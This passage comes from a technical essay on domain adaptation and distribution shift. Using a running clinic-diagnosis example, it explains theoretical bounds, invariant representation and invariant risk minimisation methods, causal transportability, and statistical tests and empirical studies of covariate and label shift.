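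In the clinic example, covariate shift alone was enough to calculate an error of 7.5% because both marker results are common at the old clinic. The proofs of these theorems instead use target inputs that never occur in the source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that giving the missing inputs some very small source probability would not change their examples. That probability has to shrink as the source sample grows, because with a fixed probability, a large enough sample would eventually reveal the outcomes for those inputs.

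Small divergence and small lambda together are sufficient, even for a learner that simply minimises source error. Covariate shift is then redundant.

### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible inputs

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, remove the objection about missing inputs by requiring every set of inputs to be at least half as common in the source as in the target. They also assume covariate shift, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect model for the target. In ordinary learning, a learner needs very few examples for a class this simple.

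Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact result. Let N be the number of possible inputs. For some such class, no algorithm can achieve a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem of this kind if the source and target samples together number fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N), where ε + δ < 1/2.

If a clinic recorded 30 yes-or-no findings per patient, there would be about a billion possible inputs, and with ε = δ = 0.1 the learner would need at least 25,000 cases. With 60 findings it would need more than 800 million. The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. In samples much smaller than √N, the same input seldom appears twice, so the labeled source cases seldom share an input with any target case the learner has seen.

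The theorem limits learning, but under the same assumptions the density-ratio bound still limits an existing model's target error to twice its source error, however many inputs are possible. Learning is hard here because the known class contains a model that fits the target perfectly but may fit the source badly, so low source error doesn't show which model in the class is right. Ben-David notes that source data alone are enough if the learner knows a simple class that contains a perfect source model.

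Ben-David and Urner also found settings where most of the large sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually cheaper, and the number of source labels needed returns to its ordinary level. Another option is to assume that similar inputs usually have the same outcome. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each target case the outcome of the most similar source case, then has a guarantee that doesn't depend on N. Part of that guarantee depends on the number of source cases, m, and shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(k+1)) for k input variables. With ten variables, halving that part takes about 2,000 times as many source cases.

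### Matching representations can increase the error

The bound suggests a training method. A representation g turns each input into features, and a function h predicts the outcome from them. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, the divergence is zero. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, had already called a good representation crucial for adaptation, and later researchers trained neural networks to find one. In a common version, one network learns features while another is trained to predict from them which environment a case came from. The first network is trained to produce features that give low source error and make the second network's predictions inaccurate.

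This reduces two terms of the bound but does not account for lambda, which also depends on the representation. If the only input is a yes-or-no marker and its rate differs between the two environments, a representation can make the input distributions match exactly only by discarding the marker. The divergence at the clinic then falls from 0.3 to 0, but every patient gets the same prediction, and under covariate shift lambda rises from 13.5% to 22% + 47.5% = 69.5%.

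A developer would notice that failure, because source error rises from 6% to 22%. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case where source error stays at zero:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Evenly spread from −1 to 0 | Evenly spread from 1 to 2 |
| Outcome is 1 when | x is above −0.5 | x is below 1.5 |
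| Representation | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Features | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 |
| Outcome is 1 when | The feature is above 0.5 | The feature is below 0.5 |

Before the transformation, a model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both environments, so λ = 0. Afterwards, the feature distributions match exactly, but each feature value has opposite outcomes in the two environments. Any prediction from the features is wrong in exactly one of them, so the two errors add up to 1, and a model with no source error is wrong about every target case. The bound still holds, but λ is now 1, so it doesn't rule out any level of target error.

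Reversed laboratory codes could produce the same failure. Suppose that at both clinics half of the patients have the marker and only they are sick, but the new laboratory records the marker's presence as 0 instead of 1. A model that knows the code and the laboratory can diagnose every patient correctly. If the laboratory's name is dropped, both clinics have the same distribution of inputs, but no model works at both. In both examples, the representation gives a source case and a target case the same features although their outcomes differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses the information that such irreversible transformations destroy.

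Zhao and colleagues propose a bound without lambda. It is the sum of the source error, a divergence similar to d/2, and the average difference between the outcome probabilities in the two environments. The average is taken over source or target inputs, whichever gives the smaller value. At the clinic, the last term is zero under covariate shift, and the bound is 36%. They state the bound for any class of models, but it fails for some. If the class contains only the two models that give everyone the same prediction, the divergence is zero, and the bound for calling everyone healthy is 22%, although the actual error is 47.5%. The bound does hold if the class also contains the true outcome probabilities of both environments. Computing the difference in outcome probabilities still requires target labels, as computing lambda does.

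They also prove a lower limit on the error of any method that matches representations when outcome frequencies differ. In a simple version of the argument, the features have the same distribution at both clinics, so the model calls the same share of patients sick at both. Under covariate shift, 22% of the old clinic's patients and 47.5% of the new clinic's are sick. The model's error at each clinic is at least the gap between the share it calls sick and the share who are sick. Whatever share it calls sick, the two gaps add up to at least 25.5 percentage points, the difference between the two rates, so the two errors do too.

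The version that Zhao and colleagues prove also covers imperfect matching. Let d_Y and d_Z be the Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1, between the two sets of outcome frequencies and between the two distributions of features. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

R_P + R_Q ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

With exact matching, this gives only 2.6% at the clinic, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not always the tightest. The limit applies even if the method uses a different transformation in each environment.

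The experiments used networks trained to recognise handwritten and photographed digits from three collections in which the digits occur with different frequencies. In four transfers between collections, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually, while source accuracy kept improving. The theory predicts this decline when outcome frequencies differ, but these four comparisons don't separate the effect of differing frequencies from other effects of long training. A developer without target labels would have seen only that source accuracy was rising and the features were becoming more similar.

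Zhao and colleagues recommend matching outcome frequencies as well as features. That would remove the cause of their lower limit, but it would not make the method safe. In their counterexample, the outcome frequencies already match, since half the outcomes in each environment are 1, but the model with no source error is still wrong about every target case.

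## Using several environments to find what stays stable

Labelled data from several environments show how each input relates to the outcome in those environments, which unlabelled inputs can't show. This evidence can support two restrictions. The analyst may argue that some inputs keep the same relation to the outcome everywhere, or may treat the environments as a random sample from a population and estimate how often the model fails in that population.

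### A stable mechanism in a small causal graph

Suppose two established clinics record the marker and also whether each patient has a prescription for the disease. The marker affects the chance of disease, and doctors prescribe mostly to the sick:

marker → disease → prescription.

An arrow from one variable to another in a causal graph means that changing the first can change the second. At both clinics, 90% of patients with the marker are sick, as are 5% of patients without it. The marker rate is 20% at the first clinic and 40% at the second. Doctors prescribe to 95% of sick patients at the first clinic and 90% at the second, and to 1% of healthy patients at both.

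| Inputs | Disease rate, first clinic | Disease rate, second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 39% |
| Marker | 90% with, 5% without | 90% with, 5% without |
| Prescription | 96% with, 1.4% without | 98% with, 6.1% without |
| Both: marker but no prescription | 31% | 48% |

Only the marker has a stable relation to the disease, but the most accurate classifier at both clinics predicts from the prescription alone. Its error is 1.9% at the first clinic and 4.5% at the second, compared with 6% and 7% for the classifier that predicts from the marker.

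The new clinic runs its model before a doctor has seen the patient, so nobody has a prescription yet and the prescription classifier labels everyone as healthy. If the marker keeps its relation to the disease, the prescription classifier has an error of 47.5%, compared with 7.5% for the marker model.

When a relation like this stays stable, the change between clinics is covariate shift with the marker as the only input. This gives a bound even without data from the new clinic. The marker model's error is a weighted average of 10% and 5%, so it is at most 10% however common the marker is.

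Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl study transportability, meaning when a conclusion from one population carries over to another. They add a node to the causal graph for each mechanism that may differ between the populations. Their paper *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for calculating a causal effect in the target from source experiments and target observations. The clinic's prediction problem needs only a simpler check. The added nodes point to the marker, because its rate may change, and to the prescription, because doctors' habits may change. Given a patient's marker result, neither node carries further information about the disease, so the old disease rates for each marker result still apply. Rates based on both the marker and the prescription would not carry over, because what a prescription indicates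 depends on the doctors' habits. If a node also pointed to the disease, for example because diagnostic criteria may differ, even the rates based on the marker alone would no longer apply. The analyst needs knowledge of the clinics to justify leaving that node out.

### Testing every set of inputs

If the analyst doesn't know the graph, data from several environments can rule out some candidates. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, propose a search with three steps:

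1. For every subset of the inputs, test at level α whether the outcome has the same relation to those inputs in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test doesn't reject.
3. Return the inputs that all the kept subsets have in common.

With enough records from the two clinics, the method rejects every subset except {marker}. If the marker rate had been 20% at both clinics, the disease rate would have been 22% at both. The method would then have kept the empty subset too, and returned no causes. With a single environment, the empty subset automatically satisfies the hypothesis, so the method cannot identify any causes.

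Let S* be a set of inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all the environments. With probability at least 1 − α, every input the method returns belongs to S*. This is because the method can return an input outside S* only if the test wrongly rejects S*, which happens with probability at most α. The direct causes of the outcome form such a set, provided no environment interferes with the outcome itself.

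This theorem protects against false causes but doesn't guarantee accurate prediction. The method may miss some causes, and the ones it finds may not have a stable relation to the outcome on their own. For instance, if age also affects the disease, the disease rate among patients without the marker changes with the mix of ages.

Passing the test is also weak evidence when the environments are similar or the samples are small. Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that switched off genes one at a time. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passed the test, "at least approximately".

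### Learning a stable representation

The search needs inputs that are meaningful individually, which the pixels of a photograph are not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows stand in pasture in one set of photographs and 90% in another, the link between cows and pasture varies, and a learner could use that variation to discard the link.

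Their method looks for a representation g on which a single predictor h is the best possible in every training environment. With R_e for the risk in environment e, it solves

minimise Σ R_e(h∘g) over g and h, where h has the lowest risk on top of g in each environment e.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a graph X₁ → Y → X₂ and two environments that differ in how noisy X₁ and Y are. A regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, but a regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the pooled data, so it relies heavily on X₂, and its error can grow without limit if a new environment changes how X₂ arises. Minimising the largest error across the training environments has the same weakness, because under mild conditions it is equivalent to minimising a weighted average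 of those errors, as Arjovsky and colleagues show.

Whether the prescription satisfies the condition depends on the loss. With squared error, the best predictor is the outcome probability, and the prescription violates the condition because patients without a prescription have a disease rate of 1.4% at the first clinic and 6.1% at the second. If the loss is the error rate, the prescription satisfies the condition because "follow the prescription" is the best classifier at both clinics.

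The exact problem is hard to solve, so in practice the method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For each environment, the penalty is the squared slope of the risk as the predictor's output is scaled up or down. A nonzero slope means that rescaling the output would lower the risk in that environment, so the predictor isn't optimal there.

### The number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out when the method succeeds in a simple model. Each case has an outcome of 1 or −1 and two groups of features. All the features are normally distributed, with means that depend on the outcome. The means of the stable features are the same in every environment. The d_e unstable features have means μ_e and variance σ_e² that differ between environments. The learner sees only a mixture of all the features, but has unlimited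 data from each of E environments.

If the mixture is linear and E > d_e, the method finds exactly the best predictor that uses only stable features. If E ≤ d_e, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training risk than the best stable one.

Counting equations shows why. Take a weighted sum of the unstable features with weights v. The odds of the outcome given this sum are the same in every environment if

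(v · μ_e)/σ_e² is the same number for every e.

Each environment adds one equation, and v has d_e free weights. If there are no more environments than weights, the equations generally have a solution, so an unstable combination of features looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images and other complex data to have far more unstable features than there are environments available.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a guarantee for linear regression that, according to a later paper's informal restatement, requires more than 2d environments for d inputs. A model with 1,000 inputs would need over 2,000 environments.

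Non-linear models do worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves like the best stable predictor on almost all training data, but behaves like a model trained in the ordinary way in environments whose centres lie far enough from the training ones. If the unstable features in those environments have the opposite relation to the outcome from the one in training, its accuracy is close to zero. Its penalty on the training data is small because it can use stable features wherever training cases occur and unstable ones elsewhere.

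### Stable features with new values

More training environments don't help if they all leave out the same cases. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies classification in which a linear boundary on the stable features determines the outcome, apart from random errors at a fixed rate q. Its Theorem 2 assumes that the stable features stay within a bounded range in training and that no training case lies on or arbitrarily close to the boundary. For every deterministic algorithm, there is then a permitted environment where its error exceeds q, the error rate of the true boundary.

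Suppose the clinics measure the marker's concentration, every patient so far has been below 8 units or above 12, and only those above 12 are sick. The true cut-off could be 9 or 11. If every patient at a new clinic is at 10, they are all sick under the first cut-off and all healthy under the second, so any fixed classifier is wrong about all of them in one of the two cases. Data from a thousand more clinics would not settle which cut-off is right if none of them had patients between 8 and 12. Linear regression avoids this problem because a line fitted on one range also determines the predictions outside it.

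Given the theorem, the natural remedy is to require support overlap on the stable features, meaning that every value they take in a new environment has occurred in training. In the same setting, Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the combinations of stable and unstable features in the new environment have all occurred in training, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both succeed. If the unstable features take new values, both fail. In this case, therefore, the guarantee comes from the overlap, and searching for invariance adds nothing.

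To cope with new values of unstable features, Ahuja and colleagues look for representations that predict well and choose the one with the least entropy, meaning the one that carries the least information. On one artificial problem with three training environments, the error was 42% for ordinary training, 45% for invariant risk minimisation and 0% for invariance combined with low entropy. With six environments, the error was 43% for the combination but 2% for low entropy without the invariance condition.

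Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that support overlap is stronger than necessary. It is enough that every linear classifier that is best on the stable features in training is also best in the new environment. This weaker condition is harder to check because it depends on outcomes in the new environment. They also construct a case where preferring low entropy fails. The stable feature takes six values, while an unstable one takes two values per environment and separates the classes perfectly in training. The method can choose the unstable feature because it is simpler. That feature's sign is reversed in the new environment, so the classifier is wrong every time.

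### Choosing the right condition

Many methods require the representation to satisfy a statistical independence condition, and the correct condition depends on the causal graph. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) compares the ways an attribute that doesn't cause the outcome, such as a picture's background, can become correlated with it.

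At the clinic, the disease causes the prescription. Among sick patients, those with and without a prescription have the marker equally often, and the same is true among healthy patients. The representation should therefore be independent of the prescription within each outcome. Requiring independence across all patients would be wrong, because patients with a prescription have the marker more often, so the representation would have to discard the marker.

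Now suppose a pollutant causes both the disease and a skin rash, and is unrelated to the marker. The marker and the rash are then independent across all patients, but not among the sick, because a sick patient without the marker is more likely to have been exposed to the pollutant. Requiring independence within each outcome is therefore wrong in this case.

Kaur and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 3.1) that no single independence condition is valid for every type of relation. Any algorithm that always imposes the same condition will, on some dataset, fail to learn a predictor with the same risk in all the environments that the graph allows. The user has to specify the type of relation, because it can be inferred from the data only in special cases. Even the right conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because unrecorded attributes may still influence the representation.

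### A stable representation that nobody can find

Knowing that a suitable representation exists doesn't identify it. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that a known class of representations contains at least one with three properties:

| Property | Data needed to check it |
|---|---|
| It keeps the information needed for the best source predictions | Source labels |
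| It places every target case near some source case | Source labels and target inputs |
| Source and target cases that it places close together have the same best prediction | Target labels as well |

Suppose the old clinic has two blood tests, A and B, that both diagnose every patient correctly. At the new clinic they contradict each other for every patient, and the analyst knows that one of them is still always right. Keeping either test alone satisfies the first two properties. The wrong choice gives an error of 100%, and running more blood tests doesn't help the analyst choose.

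Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. If some representation in the class has the first two properties but not the third, then for every learner, the target outcomes can be assigned so that the assumption holds but the learner fails with at least some fixed probability, however large the samples are.

A few target labels can be enough, though. In the example, one diagnosis is enough. When the candidates are all the ways of selecting K inputs out of D, the number of target labels sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly with K log D. For a fixed K, increasing D from 1,000 to a million about doubles that number.

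An analyst who can list the possible changes in advance doesn't need several environments. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) takes a set of transformations of the inputs that leave the outcomes unchanged, and chooses the model with the lowest worst-case error over the set. With enough source data, this model's worst-case error is close to the lowest that any model in the class can reach, though that may still be high. Suppose the only listed change is a laboratory that swaps the marker codes. Following the marker then gives an error of 6% or 94% on the old clinic's patients, depending on whether the codes are swapped. The deterministic rule with the lowest worst-case error is to call everyone healthy, which is wrong for 22% of these patients.

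### Environments drawn from one population

The other restriction is that the tested environments are independent random draws from a population of environments that also includes the new one. It places no constraint on mechanisms, and the joint distribution within each environment can be anything.

Fix a model and an error limit, say 10%, and let s be the share of environments in the population where the model meets the limit. The chance that n random environments all meet it is sⁿ. If s were below 95%, the chance for 59 environments would be less than

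0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485.

If all 59 sampled environments meet the limit, the analyst can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the population does. A sample of 58 is just too small, because if exactly 95% of the population met the limit, all 58 would meet it with probability 0.051, which is above the 0.05 allowed. In general, if all n sampled environments meet the limit, the analyst can claim with confidence 1 − δ that at least a share δ^(1/n) of the population does.

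| Environments tested, all successful | Share of the population that meets the limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | At least 37% |
| 6 | At least 61% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

To allow one failure and keep the 95% claim, an analyst must plan for 93 environments from the start. The calculation is invalid if the analyst adds clinics after a failure until the results meet the target, or uses any of the 59 to train or choose the model.

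Five hospitals support a share of only 55%, no matter how many patients they have. If 59 clinics belong to six chains and each chain uses one laboratory, the clinics may provide little more evidence than six draws would.

The calculation also treats the error in each environment as known. In practice the analyst estimates it from a sample, so a clinic that exceeds the limit may pass by luck. Suppose such a clinic has at most a 5% chance of passing. If s is below 95%, a random clinic passes with probability less than 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9525, and the analyst needs 62 successes instead of 59. With 1,000 labelled patients per clinic, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the 5% bound if a clinic passes only when its observed error is at most 6.1%.

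If at least 95% of clinics do have an error of at most 10%, the average error over the population of clinics is at most 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%. The claim doesn't bound the error at every clinic, because the model could be wrong about everyone in the remaining 5%.

The 59 successes guarantee nothing about a clinic outside the population. If the 59 clinics come from a list of urban hospitals that use one brand of test kit, a rural clinic with another kit could be the reversed world, and the probability of 59 successes would be the same. Hospitals that volunteer for a study are a random sample only of hospitals that volunteer. A clinic that opens next year belongs to the population only if the conditions that produce clinics stay the same.

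### Tests against ordinary training

Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on several environments so that it does well in a new one, without using any data from the new one. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared domain generalisation methods on seven image datasets, using the same networks and putting the same effort into choosing settings for each method. Ordinary training, when carefully tuned, did as well as the specialised methods.

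Kaur and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2022, with 14 earlier methods, ordinary training and their own method, which receives the type of each relation from the user. Three of the tasks used handwritten digits whose colour, rotation or both changed between environments:

| Accuracy in the new environment | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
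| Invariant risk minimisation | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| Best of the 14 earlier methods | 50.0% | 62.5% | 49.3% |
| Kaur and colleagues' method | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

Knowing the right condition helped greatly when colour changed but hardly at all when only rotation changed. On photographs of toys in which lighting and viewing angle both changed, only one of the 14 methods beat ordinary training, by 0.2 points. These figures overstate how well every method would do in an unseen environment, because Kaur and colleagues chose the settings using labelled cases that followed the test environment's distribution.

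In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causal inputs do better in new environments. They used tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each of 16 prediction tasks, they selected the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome, then trained some models on those inputs and others on all inputs. The models with all inputs were more accurate in every task, both in the original environments and in new ones. The models with only causal inputs also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to new environments.

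A stable predictor gives up some accuracy to protect against a change that may not happen. At a new clinic whose doctors prescribe as before, the prescription classifier would still beat the marker model, so a lower average score doesn't refute a claim about the worst case. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that in many popular benchmarks, the unstable relations don't change enough to hurt a model that relies on them, so these benchmarks can't show the benefit of removing those relations. It is harder to explain in this way why causal models lost just as much accuracy. That finding suggests that in those tables the relation between the chosen causes and the outcome also changed, or that the list of causes was incomplete. In either case, restricting the model to those causes would have failed to protect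 it.

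## Checking a restriction against data

Nastl and Hardt had outcomes from the new environments, so they could see that causal inputs gave no protection. The analyst at the new clinic has only marker results so far. These can contradict some restrictions, but they can't confirm any restriction on how the disease depends on the marker.

### What target inputs can refute

No test result at the old clinic was unreadable, so a single unreadable result at the new clinic would refute the overlap assumption that reweighting requires.

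Data can also contradict label shift. Label shift requires the target inputs to be a mixture of the old clinic's sick and healthy patients. The marker appears in 9/11 (81.8%) of the sick and 2.6% of the healthy, so no mixture has a marker rate above 81.8% or below 2.6%. The observed rate of 50% is well inside this range. Allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, the rate among 1,000 tested patients would have to exceed 85.7% to rule out label shift at the 5% level.

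This check is stricter when the input is more detailed. Suppose the test distinguishes strong from weak positive results. At the old clinic, 60% of the sick have a strong result and 21.8% a weak one, against 1% and 1.6% of the healthy. Under label shift, a total marker rate of 50% at the new clinic implies that 36% of its patients have a strong result and 14% a weak one. If the clinic finds 25% strong and 25% weak results, the analyst can reject label shift without diagnosing any of the new patients. Such a check is possible whenever the input takes more distinct values than the outcome.

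Covariate shift passes every such check. As long as there is overlap, the analyst can take whatever mix of inputs the new clinic reports, combine it with the old disease rates, and get a valid joint distribution. The reversed world fits the same inputs, so passing the check is not evidence for covariate shift.

The disease rate at the new clinic would be 47.5% under covariate shift and 59.9% under label shift, so data from a public registry could contradict either assumption. But even if the registry rate were exactly 47.5%, the model's error could still be anything from 2.5% to 97.5%.

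| Target data | Can it contradict overlap? | Label shift? | Covariate shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Inputs and outcome frequencies | Yes | More often | Sometimes |
| Labelled cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, at inputs that both environments share |

Many organisations run monitors that raise an alarm when recent inputs differ from the training inputs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats a well-known set of experiments on such tests, including some that remove a class from the test data. The tests detect the missing class only because removing it indirectly changes the inputs, but outcomes can change without affecting the inputs. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes an experiment on forest data that swapped the labels of two similar classes in a region containing 22% of the cases. The inputs were identical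 before and after, so every input monitor missed the swap. A test that also used the labels detected it with a signal nine standard deviations above the noise.

### A test of conditional shift

Once the new clinic has some diagnoses, the analyst can compare the disease rates for each marker result. With dozens of inputs, hardly any two patients match, so the analyst needs a more general test. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) proposes one that works with almost any classifier. The null hypothesis is that each input has the same outcome probabilities in both environments.

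1. Split the labelled cases from each environment into two parts.
2. On the first part, train one classifier to tell source from target by the inputs alone, and another to do so by the inputs and outcome together. The first gives the density ratio of the inputs. The two together give a score, V(x, y) = p(y|x)/q(y|x), which is low for outcomes that have become more likely at that input.
3. From the second part, take K target cases and give each one its own batch of m source cases.
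4. For each target case, calculate the share U of its batch that scores lower, breaking ties at random. Weight the cases by the density ratio, so that the batch resembles the target inputs.
5. Calculate T = √(12K) × (1/2 − average U), and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if T is at least 1.645.

If the outcome probabilities haven't changed, the reweighted source cases have the same joint distribution as the target cases. U is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its average is close to 1/2. If the outcome probabilities have changed, the target contains more of the outcomes with low scores, which lowers the average below 1/2.

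Suppose the outbreak really did cause a label shift between the clinics. With exact ratios and large batches, U averages 0.41, and ranking 70 patients gives the test about an 80% chance of detecting the change. Hu and Lei suggest ranking about n/ln n of the n labelled target cases, since the classifiers need the rest. The clinic would therefore need about 420 diagnoses to rank 70 patients.

A smaller change is much harder to detect. Suppose the disease rate doubles from 5% to 10% among patients without the marker and stays at 90% among patients with it. The model's error is then 10% instead of the 7.5% that covariate shift implies, but U averages 0.48. With 70 ranked patients, the test misses this change 86% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,500 ranked patients, or about 14,000 diagnoses in all, and an analyst with that many diagnoses could measure the error directly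 by counting the model's mistakes.

Failing to reject is weak evidence that the restriction holds, because the test's power depends on the size of the change, the number of labelled cases and how well the classifiers estimate the score. In Hu and Lei's simulations, batches of five source cases were enough to tell the hypotheses apart, and larger batches helped most when samples were small. The test also assumes that the two environments share all their possible inputs, so it can't check the disease rate among patients with unreadable results.

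A rejection also needs careful interpretation. When the input distributions differ, the test keeps its false alarm rate near 5% only if the estimated density ratio is accurate. Hu and Lei tried four kinds of classifier on simulated data with five inputs, and random forests produced too many false alarms in every setting. Even a real change may be harmless. If 98% of patients with the marker and 2% of the others were sick, then with enough data the test would reject covariate shift, but the model's error would be only 2%.

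Later work has kept the basic design. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) adapts the test to use p-values that give more weight to nearby cases, under similar regularity assumptions. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* reports an audit of photographs that many people had labelled. The audit detected the change when the experimenters corrupted 10% of the labels, but differences between real groups of labellers were too small for it to detect. The paper treats this as a limit on sensitivity, not as evidence that the groups label alike.

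### Which shifts occur in practice

Because tests have so little power in small samples, the analyst's view of a restriction will depend heavily on how often it has held elsewhere. The largest body of evidence is on tabular data like the clinic's, where each case is a row of recorded variables.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines shifts between places and years in five datasets built from US census and traffic records. It separates the effects of changed inputs and changed outcome probabilities using a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). The method requires labelled cases from both environments.

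Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the model's error rates at input x in the source and the target. They are comparable only at inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared input distribution S, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). It puts most weight on inputs that are common in both environments. The change in risk is then a sum of three parts:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q]).

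The middle part holds the inputs fixed and changes the outcome probabilities. The outer parts hold the outcome probabilities fixed and change the inputs, first from P to S and then from S to Q. At the clinics, 32% of patients under S have the marker, and the outbreak gives these figures:

| Part of the change | Percentage points of error |
|---|---|
| Inputs, from source to shared | +0.6 |
| Outcome probabilities at shared inputs | +8.9 |
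| Inputs, from shared to target | −3.6 |
| Total, from 6% to 11.9% | +5.9 |

The outbreak is a pure label shift, but the method attributes more than 100% of the increase to changed outcome probabilities. Cai and colleagues point out that the analyst can also run the method with the outcome in place of the input. The middle part is then zero, because the model's error rates among the sick and among the healthy are the same at both clinics. A large middle part in the original version is therefore evidence against covariate shift but not against label shift.

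Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of environments in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in outcome probabilities accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. Their introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs where this was the main cause. Changes in inputs were prominent only in a comparison between years. They suspect that outcome probabilities changed because of missing variables. For example, two people with the same census record may have different incomes because of local economic conditions that are not in the record.

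They also found that several popular benchmarks, which train on one demographic group and test on another, involve little change of this kind. A method that assumes covariate shift can look reliable on those benchmarks but fail when the model is used in another state.

Two larger studies also found changes in outcome probabilities more prevalent than changes in inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets. It describes image data as the opposite case, since a photograph usually contains everything needed to label it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the original study, and its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 training methods. In that revision, models trained to withstand the worst case over a ball of distributions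 did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model class and settings affected performance more than the type of ball or its radius.

These studies are not independent replications, because Hongseok Namkoong is an author of all of them and Liu's and Zeng's both rely on US census data. Liu and colleagues also counted only pairs with a large fall in accuracy, so their percentages describe only harmful shifts. Still, an analyst who proposes covariate shift for a table with few variables, such as the clinic's table with its one variable, should expect to have to argue for it.

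### Average thresholded confidence

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy in a new environment from unlabelled inputs. Garg and colleagues proved that no such method can work for every shift, so each one relies on a restriction on the shift, even if its users never state it. Comparing a method's estimates with real outcomes therefore tests its restriction.

Average thresholded confidence, the 2022 method from Garg and colleagues described earlier, gives each case a score for the model's confidence. It chooses a threshold t so that the share of source cases scoring below t equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target cases scoring below t. The score can be the model's highest predicted probability or the negative entropy, which is larger when the model puts most of its probability on one outcome.

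The unstated restriction is that the same threshold works in the target: Q(score < t) = R_Q(f). At the old clinic, the model has 90% confidence in its answer for patients with the marker and 95% for the others. Its error is 6%, so 6% of patients should fall below the threshold, but the 20% with the marker all have the same confidence. If the analyst breaks ties at random, 30% of patients with the marker count as below it. Half of the new clinic's patients have the marker, so the estimated error is 0.3 × 50% = 15% in all three cases, while the true error is 7.5% under covariate shift, 11.9% under label shift and 100% in the reversed world. Two confidence levels are a crude basis for the method, which Garg and colleagues designed for neural networks with a continuous range of scores.

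On such networks, Garg and colleagues report that thresholded confidence gave estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across image and text datasets. The next best method trains two copies of a model with different random seeds and estimates the error as the rate at which they disagree. Thresholded confidence's average estimation error was less than half that of this method on the small photographs in CIFAR, and a quarter to a third of it on ImageNet.

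Thresholded confidence fails on new subpopulations, with the misses of up to 18.3 points described earlier, and the rival methods did even worse. Garg and colleagues also tried to repair one rival by fitting a correction to labelled examples of earlier shifts within familiar subpopulations. The correction carried over only in part to new subpopulations. On a collection of animal photographs, it reduced the rival's average miss there from 24.4 points to 13.3, while thresholded confidence missed by an average of 10.2 points without any correction.

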